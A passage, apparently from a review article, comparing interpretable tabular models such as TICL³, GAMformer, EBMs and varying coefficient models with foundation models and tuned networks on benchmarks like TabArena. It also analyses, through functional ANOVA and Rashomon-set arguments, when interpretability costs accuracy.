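| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
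| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

TICL³ is 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 on average and beats CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. It closes 85% to 96% of the gap between logistic regression and TabICLv2, although its final step is also linear. It scores higher than the EBM and the neural additive model in all four collections, but the EBM had no pairwise interaction terms.

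On 119 regression datasets, the typical error was 0.515 for TICL³, 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.702 for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. These errors are in units of the outcome's standard deviation, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

All these results are for tables with at most 1,600 training rows, a size that favors methods built on a foundation model. The 400 neighbours make up at least a quarter of each table, so the results do not show how well the method works when they are a small fraction. Nobody tuned CatBoost or the other models for each dataset, and tuning would probably have helped some of them.

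### Where the accuracy comes from

On ten of the datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues removed parts of TICL³ to see what each one contributed. They also scored the explanations in two ways. For the deletion score, they replaced the features with their averages, starting with those that most supported the prediction, and measured how steadily the predicted probability fell. A score of 1 means it fell at every step. For the agreement score, they kept only each case's top-ranked features and measured how often a simple linear classifier could then reproduce the model's prediction.

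| Version | Accuracy | Cases with a nonzero explanation | Deletion score | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model only | 76.1% | 100% | 0.61 | 95.4% |
| Local model only | 90.2% | 68% | 0.52 | 70.7% |
| Both (standard TICL³) | 89.9% | 100% | 0.53 | 88.8% |
| Both, with 30 neighbours | 91.2% | 100% | 0.40 | 81.6% |

The local correction raises accuracy by almost 14 points, but the shared model does better on both explanation measures. This is unsurprising because a model with fixed weights responds predictably when features are removed, and a linear classifier can easily approximate it. Simple models can therefore score well on these measures even if they predict badly, so one should read the scores alongside accuracy, as Eisenberg and colleagues recommend.

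The main benefit of the shared model is that every case gets an explanation, though it adds nothing to accuracy on these datasets. Without it, the coefficients are all zero in 32% of cases, and the prediction for such a case is just the weighted average of TabICLv2's predictions for its neighbours. The local model is still right 90.2% of the time overall, so much of the accuracy probably comes from TabICLv2's choice of neighbours and its predictions for them, and less from the linear coefficients. The result for 30 neighbours is consistent with this, since a narrower neighbourhood makes the predictions more accurate but the deletion score worse.

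The problem is more obvious in a faster variant of TICL³, which fits up to 64 local models in advance and blends the closest eight for each new case. A prediction with its explanation takes about 2 milliseconds instead of 27, and the variant's average accuracy is within 0.3 points of the standard version's in all four collections. But it has a stronger penalty and no shared model, and its coefficients are all zero for 43.8% of cases in the real data and 73.3% in artificial data. The features still affect these predictions by determining which local models the variant blends, but the explanations give every feature a contribution of zero. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore don't present the variant as an equally good way to explain predictions.

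### What the contributions leave out

In the standard version too, the contributions explain only the final weighted sum. As in LocalGLMnet, a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction, here by changing which neighbours are chosen and the coefficients fitted to them. In the lending example, income has a coefficient of zero, but the applicant's low income may be why TabICLv2 matched them with borrowers for whom debt is dangerous. If a higher income led to neighbours who needed no correction, the prediction would fall from 0.53 to the shared model's 0.34, yet an applicant who read the equation would conclude that income made no difference.

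In one of the artificial tests, the outcome depends on the product of two features when a third, the switch, is below zero, and on the squares of four other features when the switch is above zero. If all the neighbours have switch values on the same side of zero, the switch hardly affects the outcome among them and can get a small coefficient, even though crossing zero would change which features determine the outcome.

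In four such tests, Eisenberg and colleagues had each method pick, for each case, as many features as the true rule used, and scored the picks from 0 (all wrong) to 1 (all right). TICL³ averaged 0.54, higher than the other interpretable models they tried. Post hoc explanations of TabICLv2 scored higher still, from 0.60 for SHAP to 0.71 for LIME. Those explanations do not produce predictions, so they are not directly comparable with TICL³, but the results show that an exact account of the final sum can identify the relevant features less accurately than an approximate account of the whole model.

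TICL³ also has some more practical limits:

- The 400 neighbours can change abruptly when a feature changes slightly, so two nearly identical applicants can get noticeably different equations.
- Categories such as region become numbered codes with a single coefficient, as if region 4 were twice region 2.
- The coefficients apply to features that the software has rescaled and reshaped, so a reader cannot interpret them as an effect per dollar or per year.

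### Neighbours with similar predicted outcomes

*Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) also fits a separate linear rule for every case, but it measures the similarity of two cases only by how close the outcomes are that a "teacher", such as the foundation model TabPFN, predicts for them. A training row whose predicted outcome differs from the new case's by one standard deviation gets 37% of the weight of a row with the same predicted outcome. The rule is a lasso fitted to the weighted training rows and one artificial row, which pairs the new case with the teacher's prediction for it.

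The main example is predicting the fuel economy of cars, in miles per gallon, from eight features. The squared error is 10.81 for a single lasso, 5.25 for TabPFN, the teacher, and 5.59 for the local rules. For a typical car, the invented row has about as much weight as 24 real rows, so the teacher has a strong but not overwhelming influence on the rule. Across 17 datasets, the local rules were nearly as accurate as the teacher. If cross-validation shows that the teacher is no better than an ordinary linear model, the method uses the linear model for every case.

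Craig and colleagues point out that their method is close to a VCM in which the only effect modifier is the teacher's prediction. This makes it easier to survey than TICL³, because one can plot every coefficient against the predicted outcome. For the cars, the plot shows that the number of cylinders helps to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient ones, while the single lasso gives it a coefficient of zero. Finding a new car's place on the plot still requires TabPFN. The method also gives nearly the same coefficients to cases with the same predicted outcome, even if the reasons for it differ. For example, an old patient with healthy kidneys and a young one with kidney failure may have the same predicted risk but need different weights on a drug's dose.

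Craig and colleagues fit their rules mostly to real outcomes, while TICL³ fits its rules to TabICLv2's predictions. If a foundation model underestimates default rates, as TabPFN-3 did on the credit data of Baesens and colleagues, linear rules fitted to its predictions will probably underestimate them too.

### Using a foundation model to build a GAM

Another approach uses the foundation model only to build the predictor. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformer, trained on artificial tables, that reads the labelled rows and outputs a GAM. It produces a 64-step curve for each feature in a single pass, without boosting or backfitting. The curves make predictions in the same way as those of an EBM. The transformer plays no part in these predictions, so people can read the whole model even though the transformer is opaque.

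On datasets with up to 2,000 rows, GAMformer ranked slightly ahead of an EBM without pairs. With pairs selected by FAST, GAMformer was about as accurate as XGBoost, while TabPFN ranked first. GAMformer did worse than the EBM on California house prices. Its typical error was about $68,200, 18% higher than the EBM's $58,000, though Mueller and colleagues call the EBM's advantage slight. GAMformer also has difficulty making use of tables more than twice as large as those it was trained on.

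Its curves revealed a flaw in the MIMIC-II hospital data. The predicted risk of death drops sharply at one value of a lung measurement, about 325. Mueller and colleagues attribute the drop to missing values that someone had replaced with the average. Doctors often skip the test for healthier patients, so patients with a filled-in value had a lower risk. The drop is easy to see on a curve that covers all patients, but a linear rule for a single patient would not show it.

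Foundation models can also help choose the interactions in a GAM. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) hides different sets of features from TabPFN to find groups of two or three whose joint effect on the prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. It repeats this for many rows and gives the most frequent groups to an ordinary EBM, which learns their surfaces from the data.

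Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 small datasets, using between one and eight interactions. Their method had an average rank of 3.5 in regression and 3.1 in classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. In a separate comparison of six models on regression datasets, an EBM with four of these interactions had an average rank of 2.4 for squared error, behind TabPFN at 1.6 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.3. These datasets had fewer than ten features and 2,000 rows, so there were few interactions to choose from. A person could still read all of an EBM with fewer than ten curves and four interactions, though interactions of three features are somewhat hard to plot.

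### Explanations from inside the foundation model

Other researchers keep the foundation model as the predictor and change its last step. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a small foundation model trained from scratch. It outputs a base value and one contribution per feature, and its prediction is their sum. A network could do this even if its contributions meant very little. During training, Sena and Azevedo therefore replace some features with values from random rows and penalise the network if its average prediction differs from the base value plus the contributions of the remaining features. This pushes the contributions towards SHAP values.

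With the penalty, ShapPFN's contributions matched those of KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate SHAP values, with an R² of 0.963 on 14 datasets with few features. Computing them took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 for KernelSHAP. Without the penalty, the contributions still added up to the prediction, but the R² was only 0.179. ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a similar network without contributions, while the much stronger TabPFN v2 reached 0.872. As with other SHAP values, two quite different models can have the same contributions for a case. A reader also cannot see how a contribution would change with the feature, because a transformer computes it from the whole table. In TICL³, the contribution is at least a visible coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

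*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) introduces KernelICL, which explains a prediction with past cases instead of features. It replaces the last layer of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, with a weighted average of the training rows' labels. Rows with representations closer to the new case's get more weight. If the weights on past borrowers who defaulted add up to 0.3, the predicted probability of default is 30%. On 55 datasets, KernelICL classified 82.9% of cases correctly, compared with 83.1% for TabICL.

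But at that level of accuracy, the weights are spread over too many rows for anyone to check. They are as spread out as equal weights on 29% of the training rows, or 2,900 rows in a table of 10,000. A version that uses only the five nearest rows is easy to inspect but scores 81.3%. The reader also has to trust how the network measures similarity. In a diabetes dataset, the five nearest patients were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. This is reassuring, but Miftachov and colleagues had to analyse many neighbourhoods afterwards to establish it.

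An unmodified foundation model may already work somewhat like this. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that TabPFN's final step resembles a weighted vote among the labelled rows, while TabICL compares the new case with a typical representation of each class.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for linear coefficients inside TabPFN. They gave it artificial data in which the outcome was αx + βy, and trained a linear formula to recover α and β from the network's internal numbers. This worked when a single table contained rows with many different pairs of coefficients, but failed when each pair had its own table. They suspect that in the first case the formula mostly identified which pair a row belonged to. If so, people cannot yet read a linear rule directly out of TabPFN and have to fit one from outside, as TICL³ does with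 TabICLv2.

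## How accurate interpretable models are on current benchmarks

On small tables with default settings, a GAM classifies about as accurately as a neural network trained on the same table. On full-size tables with tuned models, even a GA2M is clearly less accurate than the best trained networks. Pretrained foundation models are more accurate than both kinds of interpretable model in either setting.

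### Small tables and fixed settings

Eisenberg and colleagues ran several standard models on the datasets they used to test TICL³. The table gives the average percentage of cases each model classified correctly. RealMLP is an ordinary neural network with carefully chosen default settings.

| Collection (datasets) | Neural additive model | EBM without pairs | RealMLP | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
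| CC-18 (69) | 82.7 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 85.9 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 77.4 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 80.8 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

Over all 386 evaluations, the EBM is on average 0.4 percentage points behind RealMLP, 1.1 behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind TabICLv2. It beats all four trained networks in the comparison on TabArena-Lite and BeyondArena but loses to all four on TALENT.

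Some of these differences are too small to be reliable. Each test set has at most 400 rows, so an accuracy of 86% on one dataset has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Averaging over 38 datasets reduces the error a lot, but a lead of 0.3 points on TabArena-Lite could still be chance.

The neural additive model and the EBM are both GAMs, but the neural additive model scores 0.5 to 1.7 points lower. This gap must come from how the two programs fit the curves, and it is about as large as the gap between the EBM and RealMLP. A poorly fitted GAM can therefore make interpretable models in general look less accurate than they are, as in Kadra and colleagues' tests. The neural additive model here does at least beat logistic regression in all four collections.

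The limit of 1,600 training rows and the lack of tuning probably help the EBM against RealMLP and CatBoost, because flexible models need more rows to learn interactions and often gain more from tuning. Leaving out the pairwise surfaces probably hurts the EBM on at least some datasets. Measuring the net effect requires a benchmark with larger tables and tuned models.

### Full-size tables and tuned models

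Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up the best-known benchmark of this kind, *TabArena*, as a permanent public leaderboard. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies by hand and kept 51, each with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, the 51 consist of 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 tasks with more than two classes and 13 regression tasks.

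Most models are tested in three versions. The first uses default settings. The second uses whichever of the default and 200 random settings predicts best on held-out parts of the training data. The third is an ensemble, a weighted average of the predictions from several of these settings. The initial round trained about 25 million models and took about 15 years of computing time.

TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess that uses only wins and losses. A model wins on a dataset if its error is lower than its opponent's. A lead of 400 points means the stronger model should win ten times for every loss. The rating of an untuned random forest is fixed at 1,000. TabArena includes the EBM, which is presumably a GA2M here because its software adds pairwise terms by default.

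Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ratings as of June 10, 2026. TabArena has updated the leaderboard since then. The table shows the best version of each model and how often it should beat the EBM, based on its rating.

| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1673 | 91% |
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 1596 | 87% |
| RealMLP (trained network) | 1513 | 80% |
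| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1433 | 72% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1417 | 70% |
| EBM | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

The EBM can be expected to lose to RealMLP, the best trained network, on four datasets out of five. The 95% intervals for their ratings are far apart (1,232 to 1,313 for the EBM and 1,467 to 1,569 for RealMLP), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the EBM is well ahead of the linear models that many banks and insurers use.

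### How tuning and table size change the result

Eisenberg and colleagues found the EBM and RealMLP nearly equal in accuracy, while TabArena rates them 241 points apart. Most of this disagreement disappears when the same versions of the models are compared. LennartPurucker's *New LBs*, an update to the TabArena leaderboard's files, includes separate classification and regression ratings from what appears to be the leaderboard's first version, in 2025.

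| Version | EBM, classification | RealMLP, classification | EBM, regression | RealMLP, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1265 | 1253 | 1034 | 1284 |
| Tuned | 1295 | 1357 | 1092 | 1405 |
| Tuned and ensembled | 1356 | 1552 | 1136 | 1766 |

With default settings, the EBM and RealMLP perform equally well in classification, as in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests. Tuning adds 30 points to the EBM's rating and 104 to RealMLP's, and ensembling adds another 61 to the EBM's and 195 to RealMLP's. So a neural network needs much more work than an EBM to reach its best accuracy, and an analyst who won't tune or ensemble loses little accuracy by using the EBM for classification. In regression, the EBM is 250 points behind RealMLP even with default settings.

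Ensembling can also make interpretable models harder to read. Averaging several EBMs before applying the link function produces another GA2M, whose curves are the averages of the members' curves. But it contains every feature pair that any member uses, so there may be many more surfaces to read. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead produces a model that no single set of curves and surfaces describes exactly. Someone who needs a readable model may therefore have to use the tuned EBM, which scores 1,295 in classification, while a RealMLP user can ensemble freely and reach 1,552.

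Dataset size matters too. The files that LennartPurucker changed also contain what seems to be a later version of the leaderboard, with separate ratings for the 36 smaller and 15 larger datasets. The table shows how far the EBM is behind three other models, all tuned and ensembled.

| Opponent | Lead over the EBM, smaller datasets | Lead over the EBM, larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 106 | 286 |
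| RealMLP | 236 | 315 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (foundation model) | 354 | 341 |

CatBoost's lead over the EBM is much larger on the larger datasets, as expected if boosted trees need many rows to learn interactions that the EBM can't represent. RealMLP's lead also grows, though the EBM's rating on the 15 larger datasets is uncertain by more than 100 points either way. The foundation model's lead hardly changes. Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, which were limited to 1,600 rows, therefore probably understate the advantage of boosted trees, and perhaps of trained networks. Neither benchmark covers tables with millions of rows, since TabArena's datasets stop at 250,000.

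### Frequent losses can be small losses

An Elo rating reflects how often a model loses but not by how much. Suppose model A is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than model B on nine datasets and 5 points less accurate on a tenth. A wins 90% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, but its average accuracy is 0.4 points lower than B's. evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, part of the documentation for a model-ranking tool, explains that a few exceptional datasets can give a model the highest average score even though it loses most direct comparisons.

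TabArena also publishes improvability, which evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines as the average percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match that of the best model on each dataset. In the 2025 classification results, improvability was 14.9% for the EBM and 8.2% for RealMLP, both tuned and ensembled, so the EBM's error was roughly 8% higher than RealMLP's.

For yes-or-no tasks, TabArena defines the error as 1 minus the AUC. If RealMLP had an AUC of 0.900, an error 8% higher would give the EBM an AUC of 0.892. The difference in median error over the 38 classification datasets is even smaller, with 0.171 for the EBM and 0.166 for RealMLP, although these medians mix two kinds of error. Although the Elo gap is 196 points, a difference in error of this size would matter less than the quality of the data in many applications.

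Two models can have the same accuracy but differ on other measures. If a better model raises a borrower's predicted probability of default from 10% to 40%, accuracy stays the same, because both predictions are below 50% and count as "will repay". The change can affect AUC, which depends on how the model ranks borrowers by risk, and it does affect log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. TabArena uses AUC for yes-or-no tasks and log loss for tasks with more classes. Eisenberg and colleagues' accuracy scores are therefore not enough for a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities.

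Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how one averages the same errors. On the 119 regression datasets that Eisenberg and colleagues used, XGBoost had a slightly lower average error (0.587 standard deviations, against 0.601 for the EBM), but the EBM had a clearly higher average R² (0.564, against 0.501 for XGBoost). R² is based on the squared error, which gives more weight to datasets where a model fails badly, and XGBoost's errors varied more between datasets. Someone who has to use one method on many tables without checking each result might reasonably prefer the EBM.

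### Whether interpretable models lose more in regression

On TabArena, the tuned and ensembled EBM is 630 Elo points behind RealMLP in regression and 196 behind in classification. These gaps mean it should lose to RealMLP 97% of the time in regression and 76% of the time in classification.

The difference is smaller when measured by the size of the errors. In regression, improvability was 13.7% for the EBM and 2.0% for RealMLP, so the EBM's error was roughly 14% higher than RealMLP's, compared with 8% higher in classification. The EBM was about equally far from the best model in both kinds of task, but in regression RealMLP was close to the best model on nearly every dataset, so it beat the EBM more consistently than in classification.

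On the TALENT collection, by contrast, the EBM closes 45% of the gap between logistic regression and TabICLv2 in classification, and also 45% of the gap between ridge regression and TabICLv2 in regression. It closes 70% to 80% of the gap on the other three classification collections, so comparing those with TALENT's regression results would wrongly suggest that regression causes the lower figure. Eisenberg and colleagues included no trained network in their regression tests, so their TALENT results can't be used to check TabArena's result for RealMLP.

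Smaller studies are also mixed. Lou and colleagues' GA2M came about as close to random forests in regression as in classification. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the EBM with pairs did worse than an ordinary network on only one of six datasets, a regression task.

Interpretable models probably trail somewhat more in regression than in classification, at least against the best trained networks, but the strongest evidence for this comes from only 13 datasets. Part of the apparent difference also comes from the measures, because squared error changes whenever a prediction improves, while accuracy changes only when the improvement moves a case across a threshold.

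### The choice of datasets and the people who run the models

Many older benchmark datasets are poor examples of the tables that banks or hospitals use. Only 9 of the 72 datasets in CC-18 and 39 of the 300 in TALENT met the criteria set by Erickson and colleagues. Those criteria excluded duplicates, data generated by a fixed formula, and images or other non-tabular data stored as tables. CC-18, for instance, includes handwritten digits with one column per pixel, and positions from a chess variant.

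An additive model is badly suited to such data, because a single pixel or the position of a single piece means little without the others. This may explain why the EBM trails RealMLP on CC-18 and TALENT but leads on TabArena-Lite and BeyondArena, both of which come from the TabArena team. If so, an average over CC-18 or TALENT understates how well a GAM would do on a typical business or medical table. Differences in how the collections split the data could also contribute.

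Averages are also a weak guide to results on any one dataset. In the 2025 classification results, the untuned EBM came first among all 45 entries on one of the 38 datasets, while no version of RealMLP came first on any. An analyst who chose RealMLP for its better rating would have lost accuracy on that dataset. An untuned EBM takes only seconds to fit per thousand rows, so it makes sense to try one before deciding that a problem needs an opaque model.

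Several of TabArena's founders helped develop models that beat the EBM there, which could have influenced the comparison even if they didn't mean it to. David Holzmüller helped develop RealMLP and TabICL, and Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter helped develop TabPFNv2, an earlier version of TabPFN-3. Erickson and colleagues disclose this. They also took the range of settings for the EBM from its own authors, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why it did badly.

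Comparisons in papers that introduce a new model tend to be weaker. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) presents a network that predicts with a weighted sum of learned features, most of which it describes with short rules. The paper concludes that the network outperforms interpretable models, but the only interpretable models it tests are logistic regression and decision trees, which are much easier to beat than an EBM.

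Elhadri and colleagues copied the scores for the most recent networks from other papers. On a dataset about income, their model has an accuracy of 0.850 and a network called TabM has 0.857. But TabM's score comes from a single split of the data with 15 random starts, while their model's score is an average over five splits. They acknowledge this difference in method, which could easily change the scores by more than 0.007. Copied scores may also not be comparable because, as Erickson and colleagues found, datasets with the same name often have different features, or even different outcomes, in different benchmarks.

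### No broad test of simple varying coefficient models

Neither TabArena nor Eisenberg and colleagues' comparison includes boosted VCMs, LocalGLMnet, or VCMs whose coefficients depend on a few named effect modifiers. The models that people can read most easily as weighted sums are therefore the least well tested for accuracy.

Of the models Eisenberg and colleagues tested, TICL³ and MAPLE are the most similar to VCMs, since both fit a separate linear rule for each case. MAPLE uses a random forest to decide which training rows are similar to the case. Its accuracy was within about 1 point of the EBM's in all four classification collections, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In regression, its average error was 0.571, somewhat lower than the EBM's 0.601. But a person can read only one of MAPLE's rules at a time, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate a VCM that can be plotted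 in full would be.

The EBM's results on TabArena give a rough idea of what to expect from simple VCMs. A VCM whose coefficients are sums of curves in single effect modifiers is also a GA2M, so with plenty of data it can't be more accurate than the best GA2M, though its stricter form could help on a small dataset. VCMs with joint coefficient functions might do better, but the broadest evidence is still Zhou and Hooker's 12 tasks, where the results varied widely. Outside researchers can submit models to TabArena, so they could test VCMs directly without building a new benchmark.

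## When interpretable structure costs accuracy

An interpretable model predicts worse than an opaque one when the outcome depends on interactions that the interpretable model leaves out. The loss of accuracy on a given table also depends on the number of rows, the noise in the outcome, what the columns measure, and whether the opaque model was trained on other tables. An analyst can test for each of these.

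### The price of a missing interaction

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a prediction function into a constant, a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair of features, and terms for larger groups:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

If the features are independent, each component can be computed by averaging f. The constant f₀ is the average of f. The curve fᵢ is the average of f at each value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The surface fᵢⱼ is the average of f at each pair of values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus fᵢ, fⱼ and f₀. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains that these components are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

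*Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) notes that the sum of the chosen ANOVA components is the best approximation of its kind. The best GAM is therefore the constant plus the ANOVA curves. Its expected squared error is the noise plus the variance of the remaining components, so using a GAM adds exactly that variance to the error.

The true function behind the artificial data of Richman and Wüthrich makes a good example:

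x₁/2 − x₂²/4 + |x₃| sin(2x₃)/2 + x₄x₅/2 + x₅²x₆/8

The features that appear in it are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product x₄x₅/2 is a pure interaction because it averages zero at any fixed value of x₄ or of x₅. The last term, x₅²x₆/8, is only partly an interaction. Since x₅² averages 1, the term contains the curve x₆/8, and only the remainder, (x₅² − 1)x₆/8, is an interaction.

| Component | Type | Variance |
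|---|---|---|
| x₁/2 | Curve | 0.250 |
| −(x₂² − 1)/4 | Curve | 0.125 |
| The sine term in x₃ | Curve | 0.126 |
| x₆/8 | Curve | 0.016 |
| x₄x₅/2 | Surface | 0.250 |
| (x₅² − 1)x₆/8 | Surface | 0.031 |
| Total | | 0.798 |

The best GAM leaves out both surfaces, so its expected error is the noise variance of 1 plus 0.250 and 0.031, or 1.281. Adding a surface for x₄ and x₅ reduces this to 1.031, and adding the other reduces it to 1. The best GLM has an error of 1.531, so curves and surfaces contribute about equally to the improvement over it.

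A simple varying-coefficient model (VCM) can also reach a score of 1. The coefficient of x₄ is x₅/2, the coefficient of x₆ is x₅²/8, and the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ each depend only on the variable they multiply. Each coefficient is a curve in one named variable, so a person could read the whole model with no loss of accuracy.

An analyst can estimate these losses in accuracy on real data by fitting a GAM, a GA2M and an unrestricted model to the same rows and comparing their squared errors on new rows. The drop in error from the GAM to the GA2M estimates the variance of the pairwise interactions, and any further drop with the unrestricted model estimates the variance of the larger interactions. On Koike's Bikeshare data, adding pairs closed about 90% of the gap between the plain EBM and the better opaque model. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) treats a gap between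 an additive model and a random forest as a sign of missing higher-order interactions. This is often right, but poor tuning can cause the same gap, so all three models need equally careful fitting.

The variance of a fitted surface is a less reliable measure of an interaction, because the surface may contain parts of the single-feature curves. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) solves this by moving as much variance as possible into the lower-order terms. Without that step, x₅²x₆/8 would count as a surface with a variance of 0.047, 1.5 times that of the true interaction.

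If a network already exists, one can decompose it directly. Ferrere and colleagues query a model at a sample of rows and estimate its components by least squares. They found that curves and pairs often capture most of the variance in a model's output, but the variance they miss may matter when there is little noise. If a GA2M misses 5% of the variance in the example above, its error rises by 0.04. This increases the error by 4% when the noise variance is 1, but multiplies it by five when the noise variance is 0.01.

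Interactions also make a model's decisions harder to explain, even when there are few of them. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee a decision, however the other features vary within set limits. In a neural additive model, the number of checks this takes grows only in proportion to the number of features. With interactions among even a small, fixed number of features, it can grow exponentially, because two surfaces can share a feature. In one example, switching a shared feature changes one surface from −2 to 3 and the other from 3 to −2. The total is always 1, but adding the lowest value of each surface gives −4. Refaeli and colleagues show that the search becomes manageable again if the interactions are sparse and overlap little.

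### Correlated features can hide an interaction

When features are correlated, the ANOVA components are still unique under mild conditions, but Ferrere and colleagues point out that their variances no longer simply add up. Leaving out an interaction can then raise the error much less. Suppose x₄ and x₅ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Their product is then close to the square of either one, which a curve can represent. Leaving out the surface for x₄x₅/2 raises the squared error by only 0.005, compared with 0.25 when the two features are uncorrelated.

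The reduction in error depends on the correlation staying the same. If x₄ and x₅ are uncorrelated in new data, the curves that imitated the product raise the error by 0.70, which is worse than ignoring the product. A GAM can match a network on held-out rows from the same source but fail on rows from elsewhere. An analyst can check for this by comparing the two models on cases where features that usually move together do not, such as borrowers with high incomes and small loans.

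### Few rows and noisy outcomes

The calculations so far assume enough data to find the best model of each kind. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) separates approximation error, which is the error of the best model in a class, from estimation error, which is the extra error that comes from choosing a model with limited data. If the interpretable models are a subset of a larger class, their approximation error is at least as high, but their estimation error is often lower because they have fewer ways to fit the noise. The interpretable model is more accurate if the restriction lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

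The same artificial function shows how many rows it takes for surfaces to become worthwhile. For least squares without a penalty, the expected error on new rows is roughly

v × n/(n − p)

where n is the number of rows, p is the number of parameters, and v is the noise variance plus the variance of the missing components. Suppose each of the eight curves has 8 parameters and each surface has 64. With the constant, the GAM has 65 parameters, a GA2M with all 28 surfaces has 1,857, and a GA2M with only the two correct surfaces has 193. The table shows how many rows each GA2M needs before it predicts better than the GAM.

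| Noise variance | GA2M with all 28 surfaces | GA2M with the two correct surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,200 | 650 |
| 4 | 27,000 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 104,000 | 7,500 |

On smaller tables, the GAM is more accurate even though its form is wrong. Penalties on the surfaces would lower all these numbers, but the pattern would remain. More noise favors the simpler model, and choosing the right pairs greatly reduces the data needed.

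An analyst can check how the accuracy gap changes with the amount of data by training the interpretable and opaque models on a tenth, a quarter, half and all of the rows, and testing them on the same held-out cases. If the opaque model's lead is still growing at the full set of rows, the interpretable model is probably missing real patterns in the data, and more data will widen the gap. If the interpretable model leads but its lead is shrinking, the opaque model may overtake it with more rows.

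### Why noise makes a good simple model likelier

Several researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, go further and argue that noise makes an accurate simple model likely to exist. Their argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose training error is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that are in the set.

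Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, connect noise to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes the error of each model more variable. Their main proof covers yes-or-no outcomes in which chance flips each label with the same probability, below one half.
2. This variability widens the gap between errors on training data and on new data. They prove a limit on the gap for a finite set of models, but nobody can compute the limit in practice.
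3. An analyst who sees the gap in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models. On four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as they added noise.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one. They prove this for full decision trees on yes-or-no features, assuming that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong, and that some features can't produce a good tree by themselves. In their experiments on 19 datasets, the share fell as the trees or linear models became more complex.

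Random label noise brings models' error rates closer together. If two models are wrong in 10% and 12% of cases and chance flips 20% of the labels, their error rates become 26.0% and 27.2%, so the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. With a margin of 1.5 points, the second model is now in the Rashomon set. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of decision trees in the set rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments.

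A large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that it does under two main conditions. The loss must change gradually as the model changes, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. For intuition, they imagine the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 almost certainly includes a good one. They call this example artificial and say most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

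The second condition assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish. In the artificial example, every GAM has a squared distance of at least 0.281 from the true function, however much noise there is. Leaving out the surfaces raises the total error by 28% when the noise variance is 1 and by less than 2% when it is 16. More noise makes the loss smaller relative to the total error and harder to detect, but the loss itself doesn't shrink, and it could still matter to a lender with millions of loans.

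In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider the condition reasonable, partly because any boosted tree ensemble is equivalent to a single tree. But that tree is deeper than the trees in the ensemble, so the equivalence does not show that a tree small enough to read comes close to the ensemble's accuracy.

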